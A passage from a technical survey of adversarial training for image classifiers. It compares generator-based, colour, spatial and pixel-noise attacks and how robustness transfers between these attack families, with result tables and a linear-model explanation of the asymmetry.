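Here λ is the change to the code, r its budget, F the classifier and y the correct label. A small change to the code might move a window or warm the light across a whole room, which can change pixel values by far more than the usual budget of 8. But the search can only reach pictures the generator can produce, which researchers call the generator's manifold, and these seldom include photographs covered in random noise.

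Enough realistic edits could turn a bedroom into a living room, so the attack still needs a limit on how far it moves the code. The generator can also produce only the kinds of picture it was trained on. To edit a particular photograph, the attack must first find a code that reproduces it, and the copy is never exact.

### How generator-based training works

Poursaeed and colleagues mostly avoid the copying problem by starting from random codes. Their generator, StyleGAN, turns each code into style variables and combines them with noise variables. The style variables set the mean and spread of each channel inside the generator, the same two statistics that Xu and colleagues' style attack changes. Suppose a channel holds the values −1, −1, 1, 1, and its style variables multiply them by 2 and add 3, giving 1, 1, 5, 5. Changing the 2 to 1.96 and the 3 to 3.04 gives 1.08, 1.08, 5, 5. The attack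 makes tiny changes like this in many channels at once. The noise variables are grids of random numbers that StyleGAN adds after each layer to produce fine, irregular detail.

If s stands for the style variables, n for the noise variables and g for the part of StyleGAN that draws the picture, one step of the attack is

$$s^{t+1}=s^{t}-\alpha_s\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_{s} L\big(F(g(s^{t},n^{t})),\,\ell\big)$$

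$$n^{t+1}=n^{t}-\alpha_n\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_{n} L\big(F(g(s^{t},n^{t})),\,\ell\big)$$

The label ℓ is the class to which the classifier gives the lowest probability for the original picture. Lowering the loss for that label pushes the classifier towards a badly wrong answer, and Poursaeed and colleagues found this more effective than raising the loss for the correct label. On LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes and objects, the step sizes were 0.004 for style and 0.2 for noise, so ten steps can move a style variable by at most 0.04 and a noise variable by at most 2. The method does not limit how far the pixels may change.

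StyleGAN's 18 layers control an image's properties from coarse to fine. In a model of bedrooms, the first layers control the camera's viewpoint, the middle ones the furniture, and the last ones colours and materials. The attack changes one small group of neighbouring layers at a time, such as layers 1 and 2 or layers 3 and 4. The classifier trains on some images with a changed layout and others with only changed colours or materials. AdvMix, an earlier method that also uses StyleGAN, changes only the finer properties.

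The search stops as soon as the classifier misclassifies the picture. If ten steps are not enough, the method discards the picture, because longer searches tend to produce unrealistic ones. On LSUN, fooling the original classifier took an average of about 7 to 9 steps with style changes and about 4 with noise changes. The standard deviation for style changes was about 4 steps, so the limit probably discards many style edits, and presumably more as training makes the classifier harder to fool. The remaining pictures make up half of the training images, and unmodified images make up the other half.

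### Results on LSUN

The main experiment used an Inception-v3 network that sorts LSUN photographs into ten scene classes. Adversarial training raised its accuracy under the generator attack from zero to 78.4%, and its clean accuracy from 88.9% to 89.5%. Results were similar on two other datasets. For gender classification on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, accuracy under attack reached 83.6% and clean accuracy rose from 95.7% to 96.2%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack reached 76.4% and clean accuracy rose from 96.1% to 96.5%.

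Poursaeed and colleagues also tested the LSUN network against four attacks it was not trained on, and ran the same attacks on networks trained by other methods. One is a perceptual attack, which may change an image in any way as long as a neural network's measure of visual similarity stays within a limit. AdvProp trains on pixel noise, with separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked images. Each cell gives robust accuracy in per cent, with the attack success rate calculated from it in brackets. The last column averages robust accuracy over the attacks that each network was not trained on.

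| Training | Clean | Generator | PGD | Spatial | Recolouring | Perceptual | Mean, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 89.5 | 78.4 (12) | 39.4 (56) | 47.8 (47) | 52.3 (42) | 28.9 (68) | 42.1 |
| PGD | 81.2 | 6.3 (92) | 56.7 (30) | 5.1 (94) | 37.9 (53) | 2.8 (97) | 13.0 |
| AdvProp | 89.4 | 7.8 (91) | 57.6 (36) | 6.0 (93) | 38.5 (57) | 3.5 (96) | 14.0 |
| Spatial | 76.3 | 5.4 (93) | 3.1 (96) | 66.0 (13) | 4.1 (95) | 2.2 (97) | 3.7 |
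| Recolouring | 88.6 | 4.7 (95) | 7.3 (92) | 0.4 (100) | 60.7 (31) | 1.7 (98) | 3.5 |
| Perceptual | 72.4 | 18.3 (75) | 40.1 (45) | 46.3 (36) | 42.5 (41) | 30.1 (58) | 36.8 |

The generator-trained network does far better against attacks outside its own family than the networks trained on PGD, warping or recolouring. The recolouring-trained network scores 60.7% under recolouring and no more than 7.3% under any other attack. PGD training carries over to recolouring (37.9%) but hardly at all to the other three attacks.

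Two of the means in the table differ from the published ones. Poursaeed and colleagues report 22.7% for AdvProp, but that figure includes the PGD attack, which AdvProp trains on. Without it, the mean is 14.0%, barely above the 13.0% for ordinary PGD training. For perceptual training they report 36.5%, but the four scores average 36.8%.

Only perceptual training comes close to generator-based training, and the means exaggerate the gap between them because each row leaves out a different attack. On the three attacks that neither network trained on (PGD, spatial and recolouring), the generator-trained network averages 46.5% accuracy and the perceptually trained one 43.0%. This lead comes entirely from the generator-trained network's higher clean accuracy. The perceptually trained network loses a smaller share of its correct answers to PGD and spatial attacks, and about the same share to recolouring.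 Generator-based training therefore protects against as wide a range of attacks as perceptual training and sacrifices much less clean accuracy, but it does not make a network less sensitive to these attacks than perceptual training does.

### Checking the labels

Training on generated pictures is useful only if people still see the intended class in them. Poursaeed and colleagues showed online workers 4,800 adversarial pictures from ten scene classes and two object classes, half with altered style and half with altered noise. Three workers labelled each picture, and their majority vote matched the intended label for 98.7% of the style pictures and 99.7% of the noise pictures. Some style edits made the scene unrecognisable.

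In a second test, workers judged whether pictures were real or generated. They labelled 74.7% of StyleGAN's unaltered pictures as real, compared with 74.3% after noise changes and 70.8% after style changes. The attack therefore makes the pictures look only slightly more artificial.

These results are stronger evidence than is available for most semantic attacks, because the workers named the class instead of only choosing the more realistic picture. However, fooling a classifier that has become robust requires larger edits, and Poursaeed and colleagues do not report a separate check of edits made late in training.

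### Controls with other training images

Training on generated pictures can lower accuracy on clean images, as Poursaeed and colleagues found when they used a 2018 attack by Song and colleagues. The attack uses AC-GAN, a generator with its own classifier, and searches for a code whose picture AC-GAN's classifier labels as intended but the classifier under attack does not. Training on these pictures steeply raised accuracy under the same attack but lowered clean accuracy on all three datasets.

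| Data | Clean, before | Clean, after | AC-GAN attack, before | AC-GAN attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.5 | 98.2 | 12.8 | 84.5 |
| SVHN | 97.8 | 96.4 | 14.9 | 86.4 |
| CelebA (faces) | 98.0 | 96.9 | 16.2 | 85.9 |

They blame the quality of the images, because searching for images on which two classifiers disagree favours odd, ambiguous ones. A plot of image features supports this for faces, where StyleGAN's adversarial images mix with the real ones while AC-GAN's form separate clusters. However, the comparison changes the generator, the datasets and the search at once, so it does not show which of them matters.

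The other control tested whether a short, weak attack is enough to protect clean accuracy, by training on pixel noise with a budget of 4 and at most two or five steps. Clean accuracy on LSUN still fell, from 88.9% to 88.4% with two steps and 87.8% with five, and the results for CelebA-HQ were similar. So the step limit alone does not explain why training on StyleGAN's images leaves clean accuracy intact.

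A third control is missing. Generator-based training draws new pictures from random codes, so it also gives the classifier much more data. Training on the same number of unaltered StyleGAN pictures would show how much of the benefit comes from the attack.

### How well the evidence for broad transfer holds up

The results in the cross-attack table come from a favourable setting, because the generator had learned from the same collection that supplied the classifier's training and test images. Poursaeed and colleagues chose that collection, LSUN, partly because StyleGAN's creators had used it, and StyleGAN works best on one kind of scene at a time. On CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, they report only the generator's own attack, so the experiment does not show whether the robustness transfers to other attacks there. They also trained a classifier to tell cars from cats and tested it on unattacked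 ImageNet photographs, where accuracy rose from 91.4% to 92.0%.

The strength of the attacks is uncertain too, because the paper gives no budgets or step counts for the PGD, spatial, recolouring and perceptual attacks in the table, and no scores for an undefended network under them. They cannot be very weak, since each brings at least one of the other trained networks below 5%.

Poursaeed and colleagues acknowledge that their attack could be stronger, because it stops changing a picture once the classifier is wrong. Stopping early doesn't affect the score when the attack targets the network being tested, since one wrong answer is enough, but it matters when the pictures are then used on another classifier. Even so, pictures that stopped early reduced the accuracy of a classifier with a mathematical guarantee against small L2 changes from 63.1% to 21.7% with style edits and to 37.8% with noise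 edits. Early stopping also means the network trains only on pictures that barely fool it, so it may be less prepared for an attacker who keeps editing.

Lin and colleagues provide the best independent evidence on transfer. They trained StyleGAN on 69,480 photographs from ten broad ImageNet classes, then found a code for each photograph and replaced the photograph with the image StyleGAN produced from that code, so every training and test image lay exactly on the generator's manifold. They trained several ResNet-50s on these images, some with changes of up to 0.02 in each number of the code, some with pixel noise under an L-infinity limit of 4, and one with both. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. "One-step" and "50-step" are pixel attacks, and "Elastic" warps the image.

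| Training | Clean | One-step | 50-step | Code | Fog | Snow | Elastic | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.7 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Pixel noise | 73.3 | 48.0 | 38.9 | 7.2 | 19.8 | 46.4 | 50.3 | 42.0 |
| Code, one step | 80.8 | 17.2 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 11.1 | 13.8 | 34.1 | 2.3 |
| Code, five steps | 78.1 | 21.7 | 0.3 | 27.5 | 22.4 | 28.4 | 48.7 | 5.9 |
| Code and pixel noise | 78.0 | 49.1 | 37.9 | 20.5 | 31.8 | 51.2 | 56.1 | 51.4 |

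Training on changes to the code carries over to some unseen attacks. Accuracy under elastic warping rises from 1.2% to 48.7%, close to the 47.8% that Poursaeed and colleagues report for their spatial attack, and accuracy under fog and snow rises by less. But under the 50-step pixel attack, the two networks trained only on code changes score 0.03% and 0.25%. They score similarly low on the original photographs (0.19% and 0.35%), so StyleGAN's copies are not the cause.

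This is hard to reconcile with the 39.4% that Poursaeed and colleagues report under PGD. One possible reason is that they also trained on changes to StyleGAN's noise variables, whereas Lin and colleagues changed only the code that sets the style. Changing the noise variables in the finest layers is similar to adding pixel noise, which may explain the robustness. Repeating the training with the noise variables fixed would test this.

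Another possible reason is that the PGD attack was too weak. In the table above, the one-step attack reduces the ordinary network to 2.6% but leaves the five-step code-trained network at 21.7%, even though that network has almost no real robustness to pixel noise. An attack can therefore defeat other networks and still overstate the robustness of a generator-trained one. AutoAttack would be a better test of the LSUN network, but Poursaeed and colleagues did not report an AutoAttack result. Until someone runs that test, the evidence for transfer to pixel noise is doubtful, though it is fairly good for spatial attacks. The recolouring result has no independent check, because Lin and colleagues did not test a recolouring function.

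Training on code changes and pixel noise together largely removes the weakness. The combined network scores almost as well as the pixel-trained one under the 50-step attack (37.9% against 38.9%), beats it under fog, snow, warping and L2 noise, and is more accurate on clean images. Shapira and colleagues' StyleAT (2026) likewise adds pixel noise to edited faces.

### Training on pairs of generated pictures

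An earlier method uses the generator to look for small pixel changes instead of visible edits. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, search for two codes whose pictures look nearly the same but get very different answers from the classifier:

$$\max_{z,\,z'} L\big(F(G(z)),\,F(G(z'))\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|G(z)-G(z')\|_2 \le 2\rho+\epsilon$$

The attack needs no labels because it only compares the classifier's answers to two generated pictures. How far apart those pictures may be depends on ε, the pixel change to defend against, and ρ, the distance from a real image to the nearest picture the generator can make. Suppose ε is 1.5 and ρ is 0.5. If a photograph and its altered copy are 1.5 apart and each is within 0.5 of a generated picture, those two generated pictures are at most 0.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.5 apart, so a search over all pairs within 2.5 covers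 this case. If the generator is poor, ρ is large, and the search includes pairs that really do show different things.

Jalal and colleagues began with an MNIST classifier trained on L2 noise by the method of Mądry and colleagues. They found 50 damaging pairs, made one small adjustment to the classifier's weights to bring its answers for each pair closer together, and then trained it on ordinary pixel attacks for another five epochs. They repeated these steps about ten times. On real test images, the classifier's accuracy under an L2 attack with a budget of 1.5 rose from 89.9% to 96.3%, while TRADES scored 91.9%. With a budget of 2.5, it scored 95.2%, compared with 76.1% for the original classifier and 69.6% for TRADES.

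The last result should be treated with caution. A network trained for a budget of 1.5 should lose more than one point when the budget grows by two thirds, and such a small drop can mean that the attack's gradients are no longer useful. The tests used only projected gradient descent. It is also surprising that about ten small adjustments help so much. Jalal and colleagues suggest that these adjustments move the network out of a poor solution, so that further pixel training finds a better one. If so, random adjustments might work as well, but they do not report trying any.

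They also found that too many generated pairs made the network learn the generator's artefacts, sometimes until it did no better than chance. Generator-based training does not have this problem, although half of its images are generated, perhaps because StyleGAN's pictures are much better.

A similar method was applied to a gender classifier on CelebA. The classifier gave different answers to the two images in 57% of valid pairs before this training and 22% afterwards. This result only measures robustness to the attack used in training. Many of the images also had features of both classes, so the classifier's lower certainty about them may have been appropriate.

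### Editing named attributes

Unlike StyleGAN, whose variables have no names, some generators have controls for attributes such as glasses, age or hair colour, which makes it easier to say what an attack has changed. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) used two such generators, Fader Networks and AttGAN, to attack a gender classifier with 99.7% accuracy. Optimising one attribute reduced the classifier's accuracy to 52% for glasses, 35% for age and 14% for nose shape, and optimising three at once reduced it to 1–3%.

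Randomly chosen settings did much less harm than optimised ones. With ten random tries per image, the classifier still scored 96% under changes of age, so training on random attribute changes would include few of the damaging cases. With AttGAN, however, random tries did more damage than optimisation when five attributes could change. Joshi and colleagues did not report training on the attack.

*SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) edits faces to make a face recognition system mistake one person for another. Moving a single attribute control almost never worked, succeeding 0.08% of the time against one of the networks. Blending the generator's internal features for the original and edited face, with a separate weight for every feature value, raised the success rate to 100%. Without this blending, the edited faces fooled the networks at most 0.31% of the time. Most of the attack's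 success therefore comes from fine adjustments that accompany the visible edit, much like the hidden noise that Shapira and colleagues found in DiffPrivate. Training on such pictures would carry the same risk.

Qiu and colleagues tested their edits on a network trained on pixel noise to recognise ten people, but they did not train on the edits themselves. The network scored 86.7% on clean images, 46.7% under PGD and 10% under the attribute attack, compared with zero for an undefended network. The scores are all multiples of one thirtieth, so the test set probably had only 30 images, and the 10% would then be three correct answers.

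Two studies from 2023 trained on images with edited attributes and added pixel noise. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Deep Learning Models against Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Attack*, argue that changing attributes alone is too weak an attack, especially when only a few attributes may change. Their attack edits an attribute such as the width of a smile, adds noise from a second network, and uses the classifier's loss to adjust both together. They report that training on these images protects against combined attacks better than existing defences do. Because the training used the same kind of combination, this is not evidence that the robustness carries over to other attacks.

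Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Image Attack for Visual Model Diagnosis*, use AttGAN with 15 facial attributes. At each step, their attack changes both the attributes and the pixels of the input photograph within an L-infinity limit, and AttGAN then redraws the face. They report that robustness from training on these faces carries over to other gradient-based attacks better than robustness from competing methods. But the attack also changes pixels, so any better resistance to pixel attacks may not come from the attribute edits.

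### Edits by diffusion models

Newer attacks edit images with diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise from it in many small steps. These attacks work backwards from a photograph to the noise that would generate it, change that noise and run the model forwards again. *SCA* (2024) reports that earlier attacks of this kind are slow and often distort the meaning of the picture. Its attack uses a faster method of removing the noise and, to keep the content consistent, a language model that also takes images as input.

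*SCA* is an attack, but both problems matter even more in training, because a distorted picture teaches the classifier a wrong label and adversarial training needs new edits for every batch.

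## Whether robustness transfers between attack families, and why the direction matters

Training on colour attacks gives almost no protection against pixel noise or spatial warping. Training on pixel noise protects against colour attacks, but only when the colour changes are fairly small. Under large colour shifts, a network trained on pixel noise is often more fragile than one with no defence.

### Results by direction

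The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for an ordinary network and for one trained on a different kind of attack. The ReColorAdv figures come from Laidlaw and Feizi, the colour-curve figures from Zhao and colleagues, and those for hue and combined shifts from Hsiung and colleagues. Poursaeed and colleagues trained on changes to StyleGAN's style and noise variables, while Lin and colleagues changed only its latent code.

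| Direction | Training attack | Test attack | Ordinary | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour to Lp | ReColorAdv | L-infinity | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Colour to Lp | Colour curves | L-infinity | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Lp to colour | L-infinity | ReColorAdv | 3.0 | 50.6 |
| Lp to colour | L-infinity | Colour curves | 7.1 | 16.5 |
| Lp to colour | L-infinity | Hue alone | 81.8 | 70.8 |
| Lp to colour | L-infinity | Four colour shifts and rotation | 44.2 | 21.3 |
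| Colour to spatial | ReColorAdv | Warping | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Generator to Lp | Style and noise | L-infinity | not given | 39.4 |
| Generator to Lp | Code | L-infinity | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Generator to spatial | Style and noise | Warping | not given | 47.8 |
| Generator to spatial | Code | Warping | 1.2 | 48.7 |
| Generator to colour | Style and noise | Recolouring | not given | 52.3 |

In the best result, training against colour attacks improved robustness to Lp attacks by under six points. Composite training can't show whether robustness transfers from colour to Lp, because the attacks it trains on already include pixel noise. Texture training did better in a small experiment by Xu and colleagues, but their texture attack is itself partly a pixel attack.

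When models trained against Lp attacks are tested on colour attacks, the results range from a gain of 48 points to a loss of 23. The two studies of generator edits reached the same conclusion about warping but different ones about pixel noise, and only one tested recolouring.

### ReColorAdv training on a larger network

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, also tested whether robustness from training on ReColorAdv transfers to other attacks. They trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The attacks took 10 steps in training and 200 in testing, except in the two Lp tests, which used AutoAttack. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. The "perceptual" rows are for networks trained on a perceptual attack.

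| Data and training | Clean | ReColorAdv | L-infinity | L2 | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ReColorAdv | 93.4 | 65.0 | 8.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ReColorAdv, double budget | 92.0 | 81.2 | 12.5 | 8.6 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 86.8 | 54.5 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10, spatial | 86.2 | 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 |
| CIFAR-10, perceptual | 82.4 | 71.0 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 |
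| ImageNet-100, ordinary | 89.1 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-100, ReColorAdv | 90.1 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-100, L-infinity | 81.7 | 37.5 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| ImageNet-100, L2 | 75.3 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 22.8 |
| ImageNet-100, perceptual | 72.6 | 45.1 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 51.3 |

The transfer is just as one-sided as in the 2019 study. On ImageNet-100, the network trained on ReColorAdv resists that attack well but scores 0.2% under L-infinity noise with a budget of only 4. Training on L-infinity noise raises accuracy under ReColorAdv from 2.4% to 37.5%.

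ReColorAdv training protects a ResNet-50 against ReColorAdv better than L-infinity training does (65.0% against 54.5% on CIFAR-10, and 69.3% against 37.5% on ImageNet-100). This contradicts the 2019 study, in which the L-infinity-trained ResNet-32 did better than the ReColorAdv-trained one (50.6% against 45.8%). The ResNet-32 was probably too small, or its training too weak, to benefit fully from recoloured images. The two studies differ in both network size and training, so they don't show which mattered more.

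Doubling the training budget raises accuracy against ReColorAdv at its normal strength from 65.0% to 81.2%. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that training on a wider range of recolourings helps the network handle new images. The larger budget does little for transfer, raising accuracy by four points under L-infinity noise and 0.3 points under warping.

L2 training gives far more protection than L-infinity training against warping on ImageNet-100, but slightly less against ReColorAdv. The best Lp attack to train on therefore depends on which other attack family the model needs to resist. ReColorAdv limits the change to each colour coordinate, so it is more like an L-infinity attack than an L2 attack. This may explain why L-infinity training does better against it.

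### How to make budgets comparable

A comparison between attack families can mislead if one attack is allowed to make much larger changes than another. Kang, Sun and colleagues addressed this problem for pixel noise, warping and changes to JPEG-compressed data in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019). They tested five types of attack at six or seven sizes each, 32 attacks in all.

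They recommend a range of sizes for each attack. At the smallest size, a network trained on the attack should be about as accurate on clean images as an ordinary network. At the largest, the attack should greatly reduce the accuracy even of networks trained on it, or make the pictures confusing to people.

Kang and colleagues' later benchmark, ImageNet-UA, turned these rules into a procedure. For ImageNet-100, they set the smallest attack size where a trained network still scores within 3 points of 87%, roughly the accuracy of an ordinary network on clean images. They set the largest where accuracy drops below 25% or people can no longer recognise the pictures. Between these limits, they repeatedly doubled the size, trained networks at each step and recorded the best accuracy. They then picked the six sizes whose best accuracies most closely matched those for the L-infinity attack.

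The calibration has to use trained networks because an attack on a weak network can succeed without using its whole budget. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of an espresso maker, which the same attack distorts much more when the network is well defended.

The resulting score, UAR, compares a network with others that trained on the test attack itself:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

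Acc is the accuracy of network M under attack A at size ε_k, and ATA is the best accuracy achieved at that size by training on the attack. A UAR near 100 means the network does about as well as if it had trained on the attack. For L-infinity attacks of size 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the ATA values are 84.6, 82.1, 76.2, 66.9, 40.1 and 12.9, which add up to 362.8. An ordinary network has a UAR of 7.3 under this attack, so its six accuracies add up to about 26.

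The range of attack sizes tested can change the conclusion. One network trained on L2 noise seemed to defend well against slight warping, but tests with larger warps showed that its robustness had not transferred. The calibration is also imperfect, so attacks at the same position in their ranges aren't necessarily equally strong. Trained networks still score 64.7% at the largest fog setting, compared with 12.9% at the largest L-infinity setting.

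Laidlaw and colleagues calibrated their attack budgets to what people notice. Online workers saw two pictures for a second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and said whether they were the same. The workers called 4.1% of identical pairs different. The table compares the workers' answers with the error rates of networks trained on each attack.

| Attack and budget | Pairs called different | Error rate after training |
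|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 4 | 11% | 44.3% |
| L-infinity, 8 | 39% | 55.7% |
| Spatial, 0.05 | 17% | 34.7% |
| ReColorAdv, 0.03 | 14% | 14.8% |
| ReColorAdv, 0.06 | 42% | 30.8% |
| ReColorAdv, 0.12 | 75% | 71.1% |

The two ways of calibrating give opposite results for recolouring. The ImageNet-100 tests used budgets of 4 for L-infinity, 0.05 for warping and 0.06 for ReColorAdv. Workers noticed the recolouring in 42% of pairs and the other two changes in 11% and 17%, although the paper describes such budgets as similarly perceptible. ReColorAdv's budget was therefore too large judged by visibility, but too small judged by the accuracy of networks trained on the attack, because it did less damage than L-infinity noise.

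A ReColorAdv budget of 0.03 would have been a closer visual match to the L-infinity noise. L-infinity training would probably score above 37.5% against that smaller recolouring, so it may transfer better than the table suggests to colour changes that are as hard to see as the noise. Transfer in the other direction would be poor at any plausible budget, since accuracy was 0.2% even under noise that people rarely noticed.

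### Transfer to unforeseen attacks

Kang and colleagues found in their first study that robustness to warping transfers poorly. Training on larger warps generally raised accuracy under large warps but lowered it under all the other attacks. This happened across a range of warp sizes, so an unlucky choice of budget can't explain it. However, they were not sure their search for the worst warp was strong enough.

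Pixel training can also become too specialised. In the August 2019 study, Kang and colleagues averaged UAR over six attacks not used in training: L1 noise, warping, JPEG changes, fog, snow and Gabor noise, which overlays a striped pattern. An ordinary network scored 14.0. L-infinity training with a budget of 4 raised the average to 42.3, but a budget of 32 raised it only to 31.8. Between those two budgets, the score against L-infinity noise rose from 72.1 to 88.1, so testing on that attack alone would have made the stronger training look better.

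L2 training did best on its own, with an average of 50.7, and helped substantially against every attack except fog. Fog adds a large, smooth, pale pattern to the picture, so it is the attack in the set most like a change of brightness. L2 training's failure against fog fits pixel training's weak protection against large colour shifts.

The same benchmark included a ResNet-50 trained partly on ImageNet photographs restyled as paintings. Its average score was 14.6, compared with 13.2 for an ordinary ResNet-50, and its score against L-infinity noise was 2.9, compared with 2.7. Training on random styles therefore gave little protection against either pixel noise or unfamiliar attacks.

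A 2023 revision of ImageNet-UA by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues added several attacks that involve colour. It has nineteen attacks outside the Lp families, and its main score is the average accuracy on eight of them. One of the eight, Glitch, greys out the picture, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels separately in each bar. Kaleidoscope lays coloured polygons over the picture, much like the patterns Zimmerli and colleagues used in training, and Wood overlays rings like those in a plank. The full collection also has attacks named HSV and Texture, but they don't count towards the main score.

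The table gives accuracy in per cent on the full ImageNet dataset. The L-infinity test uses a budget of 4.

| Network and training | Clean | L-infinity | Eight-attack mean | Wood | Glitch | Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 23.9 | 14.4 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, L2 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 19.4 | 12.2 | 0.3 |
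| ConvNeXt-base, L-infinity | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 | 47.9 | 12.9 | 2.5 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 34.4 | 21.4 | 16.1 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 39.7 | 17.7 | 46.2 |

On ResNet-50, L-infinity training helps against Glitch and Wood but hardly at all against Kaleidoscope. Robustness from L-infinity training can therefore transfer to one attack that adds colour to a picture but not to another, as Zhao and colleagues also found in their tests with ReColorAdv and ColorFool.

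Large modern networks do better against both colour attacks without any adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2-large has no resistance to L-infinity noise, but it does better than the L-infinity-trained ConvNeXt-base under Glitch and Kaleidoscope. The two networks differ in size, design and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. It is consistent with Zimmerli and colleagues' 2025 finding that the largest DINOv2 model loses very little accuracy under random hue shifts.

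### The asymmetry in a linear classifier

A linear classifier, much simpler than any network in these studies, can illustrate why the direction matters. It multiplies each pixel value x_i by a weight w_i and adds up the results, plus a constant c:

$$s(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i + c$$

A positive score means one class and a negative score means the other. The picture is grey for simplicity, so each pixel has one value from 0 to 1.

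A brightness shift adds the same amount b to every pixel, which changes the score by

$$\sum_i w_i(x_i+b)-\sum_i w_i x_i = b\sum_i w_i$$

Positive and negative weights cancel in this sum. An L-infinity attack of size e can prevent the cancelling by raising pixels with positive weights and lowering pixels with negative ones. Every pixel then pushes the score the same way, and the largest possible change is

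$$e\sum_i |w_i|$$

Suppose a model has 100 weights, 50 equal to 0.1 and 50 equal to −0.1. They sum to zero, so a brightness shift doesn't change the score as long as no pixel reaches black or white. But their absolute values sum to 10, so a change of 8/255 per pixel can move the score by 10 × 8/255, or about 0.31. Pixel noise of that size can take a picture's score from 0.2 to −0.11 and change its class.

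Adversarial training pushes on these two sums separately. If y is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and ℓ is a loss that grows as its argument falls, then the worst-case losses are

$$\ell\Big(y\,s(x)-B\,\Big|\sum_i w_i\Big|\Big)\quad\text{and}\quad \ell\Big(y\,s(x)-e\sum_i|w_i|\Big)$$

for brightness shifts of up to B and pixel noise of up to e. Training on brightness can remove its whole penalty by making the weights sum to zero. That is a single equation, which leaves 99 of the 100 weights free to take any value. The individual weights can stay large, so the classifier can remain just as vulnerable to pixel noise as before.

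Training on L-infinity noise has to reduce the sum of the absolute weights relative to the scores of typical pictures. Halving every weight and the constant would not help, because the scores would halve too. The reduction also limits the harm from brightness, because the sum of the weights can never exceed the sum of their absolute values. A brightness shift of b can therefore change the score by at most b times the sum of the absolute weights, a limit that grows with b. A classifier that withstands pixel noise of 8 must withstand a brightness shift of 8, but may fail under a shift of 51, the most that composite training allows.

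### Small recolourings and large shifts

ReColorAdv fits between brightness shifts and pixel noise. It can change different colours in different directions, but pixels of the same colour must move together. In the grey picture, if each shade may change by up to r, recolouring can change the linear score by at most

$$r\sum_{g}\Big|\sum_{i\in g}w_i\Big|$$

where g runs over the shades in the picture. The weights can cancel within a shade but not between shades. If all pixels have the same shade, this is the formula for brightness. If no two pixels do, it is the formula for L-infinity noise.

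For example, suppose the 100 pixels come in ten shades, with ten pixels of each. In five shades, seven weights are 0.1 and three are −0.1. In the other five, three are 0.1 and seven are −0.1. The weights still sum to zero, so brightness has no effect, but each shade contributes 0.4 to the recolouring sum, for a total of 4. With ReColorAdv's RGB limit of 0.1, the score can move by 0.4, more than the 0.31 from pixel noise of 8.

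This helps explain why L-infinity training protects against ReColorAdv. The RGB limit is only about three times the usual L-infinity budget, and cancelling within each colour makes up for some of the difference. Shrinking the absolute weights also lowers the limit on what recolouring can do. The protection should fade as the recolouring budget grows. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues' L-infinity-trained network scored only 20.1% under a version of ReColorAdv that was probably stronger than the original.

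The formula may also explain why training on ReColorAdv transfers a little on CIFAR-10 (8.5% under L-infinity noise) but not on ImageNet-100 (0.2%). A CIFAR-10 picture has only 1,024 pixels, so fewer of them share a colour and recolouring is closer to pixel noise. This is a guess, because the datasets also differ in other ways.

The linear limit explains why L-infinity training might not help against large shifts, but not why it would make a network worse than one with no defence. To make the network worse, the training must also disturb a balance that the ordinary network had.

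In the linear example, L-infinity training could do so by dropping weights. Suppose the 50 positive weights are on an object and the 50 negative ones are on its background, so the classifier measures how much brighter the object is than its surroundings. If the background varies little between pictures, training could set the background weights to zero and adjust the constant to keep the scores about the same. The next table gives the largest change in score under each attack. A picture with a score of 0.2 is safe if that change is smaller than 0.2.

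| Weights | Pixel noise of 8 | Brightness shift of 8 | Brightness shift of 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 at 0.1, 50 at −0.1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 at 0.1, 50 at 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

Dropping the background weights stops pixel noise from changing the picture's class. A small brightness shift still doesn't change the class, but a large one, which had no effect before, now changes it easily.

The measured results show the same pattern. When Hsiung and colleagues attacked brightness alone on CIFAR-10, with shifts of up to 51, the attack succeeded 3.3% of the time against the ordinary ResNet-50 and 11.7% against the L-infinity-trained one. This does not prove that the lost balance is the cause. One could test that directly by calculating how each pixel value affects the score in both networks, then comparing the plain sum of these effects with the sum of their absolute values. If the explanation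 is right, the effects should cancel less in the L-infinity-trained network.

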